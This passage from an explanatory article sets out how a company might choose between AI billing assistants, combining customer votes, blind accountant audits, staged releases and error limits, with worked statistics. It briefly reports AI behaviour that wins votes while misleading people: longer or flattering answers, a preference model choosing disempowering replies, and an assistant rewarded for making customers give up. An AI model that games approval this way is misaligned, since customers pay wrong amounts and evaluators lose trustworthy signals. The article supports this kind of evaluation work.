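| One standard deviation longer against average length | 60% |

Voters evidently notice bad answers more than small mistakes. The extra length increases the log-odds of winning a vote by 0.39, while raising accuracy from 7 to 10 increases them by 0.29. A longer answer with an accuracy of 7 would therefore beat a perfect answer of average length about 52% of the time. In an answer about a bill, the difference between 7 and 10 might be one wrong amount.

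A reward model trained on preferences may not share every weakness of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then had a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness choose the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as random ones, so it provided no real protection, though it did better than the thumbs ratings would suggest.

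Together, these studies support using votes to remove poor candidates and to compare qualities that people can observe. They give much less support for using votes to choose between two fluent assistants that differ in how often they are subtly wrong. People compare language models on Compar:IA, a website backed by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) likewise notes that the site's ranking measures preference and doesn't directly measure factual accuracy.

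### Having experts audit a sample

The billing company's cheapest check is to have accountants examine a random sample of answers. The accountants need the invoices and enough time to recalculate the amounts, because if they skim an answer for a minute, they can miss the same errors a customer would. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's outputs can also be fooled.

Before anyone sees an answer, the company should define what counts as a serious error, such as one that would lead a customer to pay the wrong amount or miss a deadline. The accountants should judge both candidates' answers to the same questions without knowing which candidate wrote them or which answer customers preferred. A second accountant should independently check some of the answers, since the rate of serious errors means little if accountants can't agree on what counts as one.

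Suppose a later training run produces two new candidates, again called B and C, and the accountants check both candidates' answers to 300 questions:

| Candidate | Serious errors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 27 | 9% | 6.3% to 12.8% |
| C | 12 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.9% |

If the two candidates' errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 9 points. C is very probably more reliable, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

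An audit this small can't rule out rare but serious failures. If an assistant reveals another customer's details once in every 1,000 answers, a random sample of 300 will miss the problem 74% of the time. The company should look for rare failures separately, by writing questions that might provoke them and by reading conversations that led to complaints. It should leave those cases out when calculating the ordinary error rate, because they would inflate it.

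### Measuring outcomes in a staged release

Accountants can tell whether an answer is correct, but not whether a customer will understand it or act on it. To find that out, the company can release the candidates to a small share of its customers:

1. Assign 5% of customers to B and 5% to C at random, and leave the rest with the incumbent.
2. Keep each customer with the same assistant for the whole trial, including anyone who stops using it.
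3. Compare outcomes chosen in advance, such as how often customers contact the company again about the same bill within 30 days.
4. Withdraw a candidate at once if its harmful errors pass a limit set before the trial.

Random assignment matters because customers who volunteer for a new assistant may differ from those who don't. The trial also has to last long enough for the consequences to appear, since a customer who believes a wrong answer may not discover the mistake until the next bill arrives.

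Detecting a small change takes many customers. If 10% of the incumbent's customers have to make contact again, detecting a reduction to 8% with a candidate takes about 3,200 customers per group, for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a reduction to 9% takes about 13,500 per group. Detecting an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction would take about 390 people per group, but few companies would think to measure social satisfaction.

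OpenAI's live trial of the GPT-4o update shows why the choice of measure matters. Thumbs ratings and preferences are still votes, even when they come from real users. The tutoring study described earlier used a better measure, an exam that students took after using the software.

Outcome measures can also mislead. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found that reported productivity effects were often positive but depended on how researchers measured and reported them. The billing company could easily reward an assistant that makes customers give up, because customers who give up stop contacting the company. It should also track late payments and later corrections to bills, which would probably rise if customers were giving up.

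### Requirements that come before the ranking

The company may be unwilling to accept some failures in exchange for a higher win rate. It can set a requirement and remove every candidate that fails it before ranking the rest. With a limit of 8% on serious errors, B fails because its measured rate is 9%. C passes with some confidence because its whole interval is below 8%. If the limit were 5%, C's measured rate of 4% wouldn't be enough, because its true rate could be as high as 6.9%.

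OpenAI promised a requirement of this kind after the GPT-4o update, committing to block launches over hallucination and deception even when user trials look good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. Under the new rule, doubts like those of its expert testers could stop an update that users like.

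Requirements only protect against failures that someone has thought to test for. They also become less reliable if engineers keep submitting new checkpoints until one passes by luck, so the checkpoint the company intends to deploy should pass again on new questions.

### Choosing between B and C

Now suppose the company has set no fixed limit and has to weigh preference against errors. B won 56% of 1,600 votes against the incumbent, and C won 54% of another 1,600. Both are clearly ahead of the incumbent if the votes are independent. B's lead over C is 2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 5.4, so customers could prefer C to B.

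Per 100 questions, deploying B instead of C would bring 2 extra wins and 5 extra serious errors. Let c be the cost of one serious error, measured in wins. C is the better choice if

54 − 4c > 56 − 9c

which means c > 0.4. The company should therefore choose C if it thinks one serious error does more harm than 0.4 of an extra win does good. It's hard to imagine a billing company that wouldn't, since a win may mean only that a customer found the wording a little clearer.

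(The cost c should leave out any harm that the votes already reflect. If customers spot an error and vote against the answer, B has already lost a win for it. The accountants' sample can show how often that happens, if customers vote on the same answers.)

The incumbent needs an audit too, because keeping it is also an option. Say the accountants find serious errors in 6 of its 300 answers, or 2%. Its win rate against itself is 50%, so the three assistants compare as follows, in wins per 100 questions minus the cost of errors:

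| Cost of one serious error, in wins | B | C | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.2 | 53.2 | 49.6 |
| 0.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 47 | 50 | 48 |
| 2 | 38 | 46 | 46 |
| 10 | −34 | 14 | 30 |

B is best if an error offsets less than 0.4 wins, C is best between 0.4 and 2, and the incumbent is best above 2. If an error offsets one win, B, chosen because it won the most votes, would score 3 points lower than C. The refined bound on this loss is 5 points, because the votes overrate B by 9 points and C by 4.

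These figures are estimates. If the company had no view before seeing the data, the probability that C is better than B is about 87% at a cost of 1 and about 97% at a cost of 2. At a cost of 2, 84% of the remaining variance comes from the audit rather than the votes, and C is level with the incumbent. The company should next pay accountants to check more answers from C and the incumbent, and keep the incumbent in place until they have finished.
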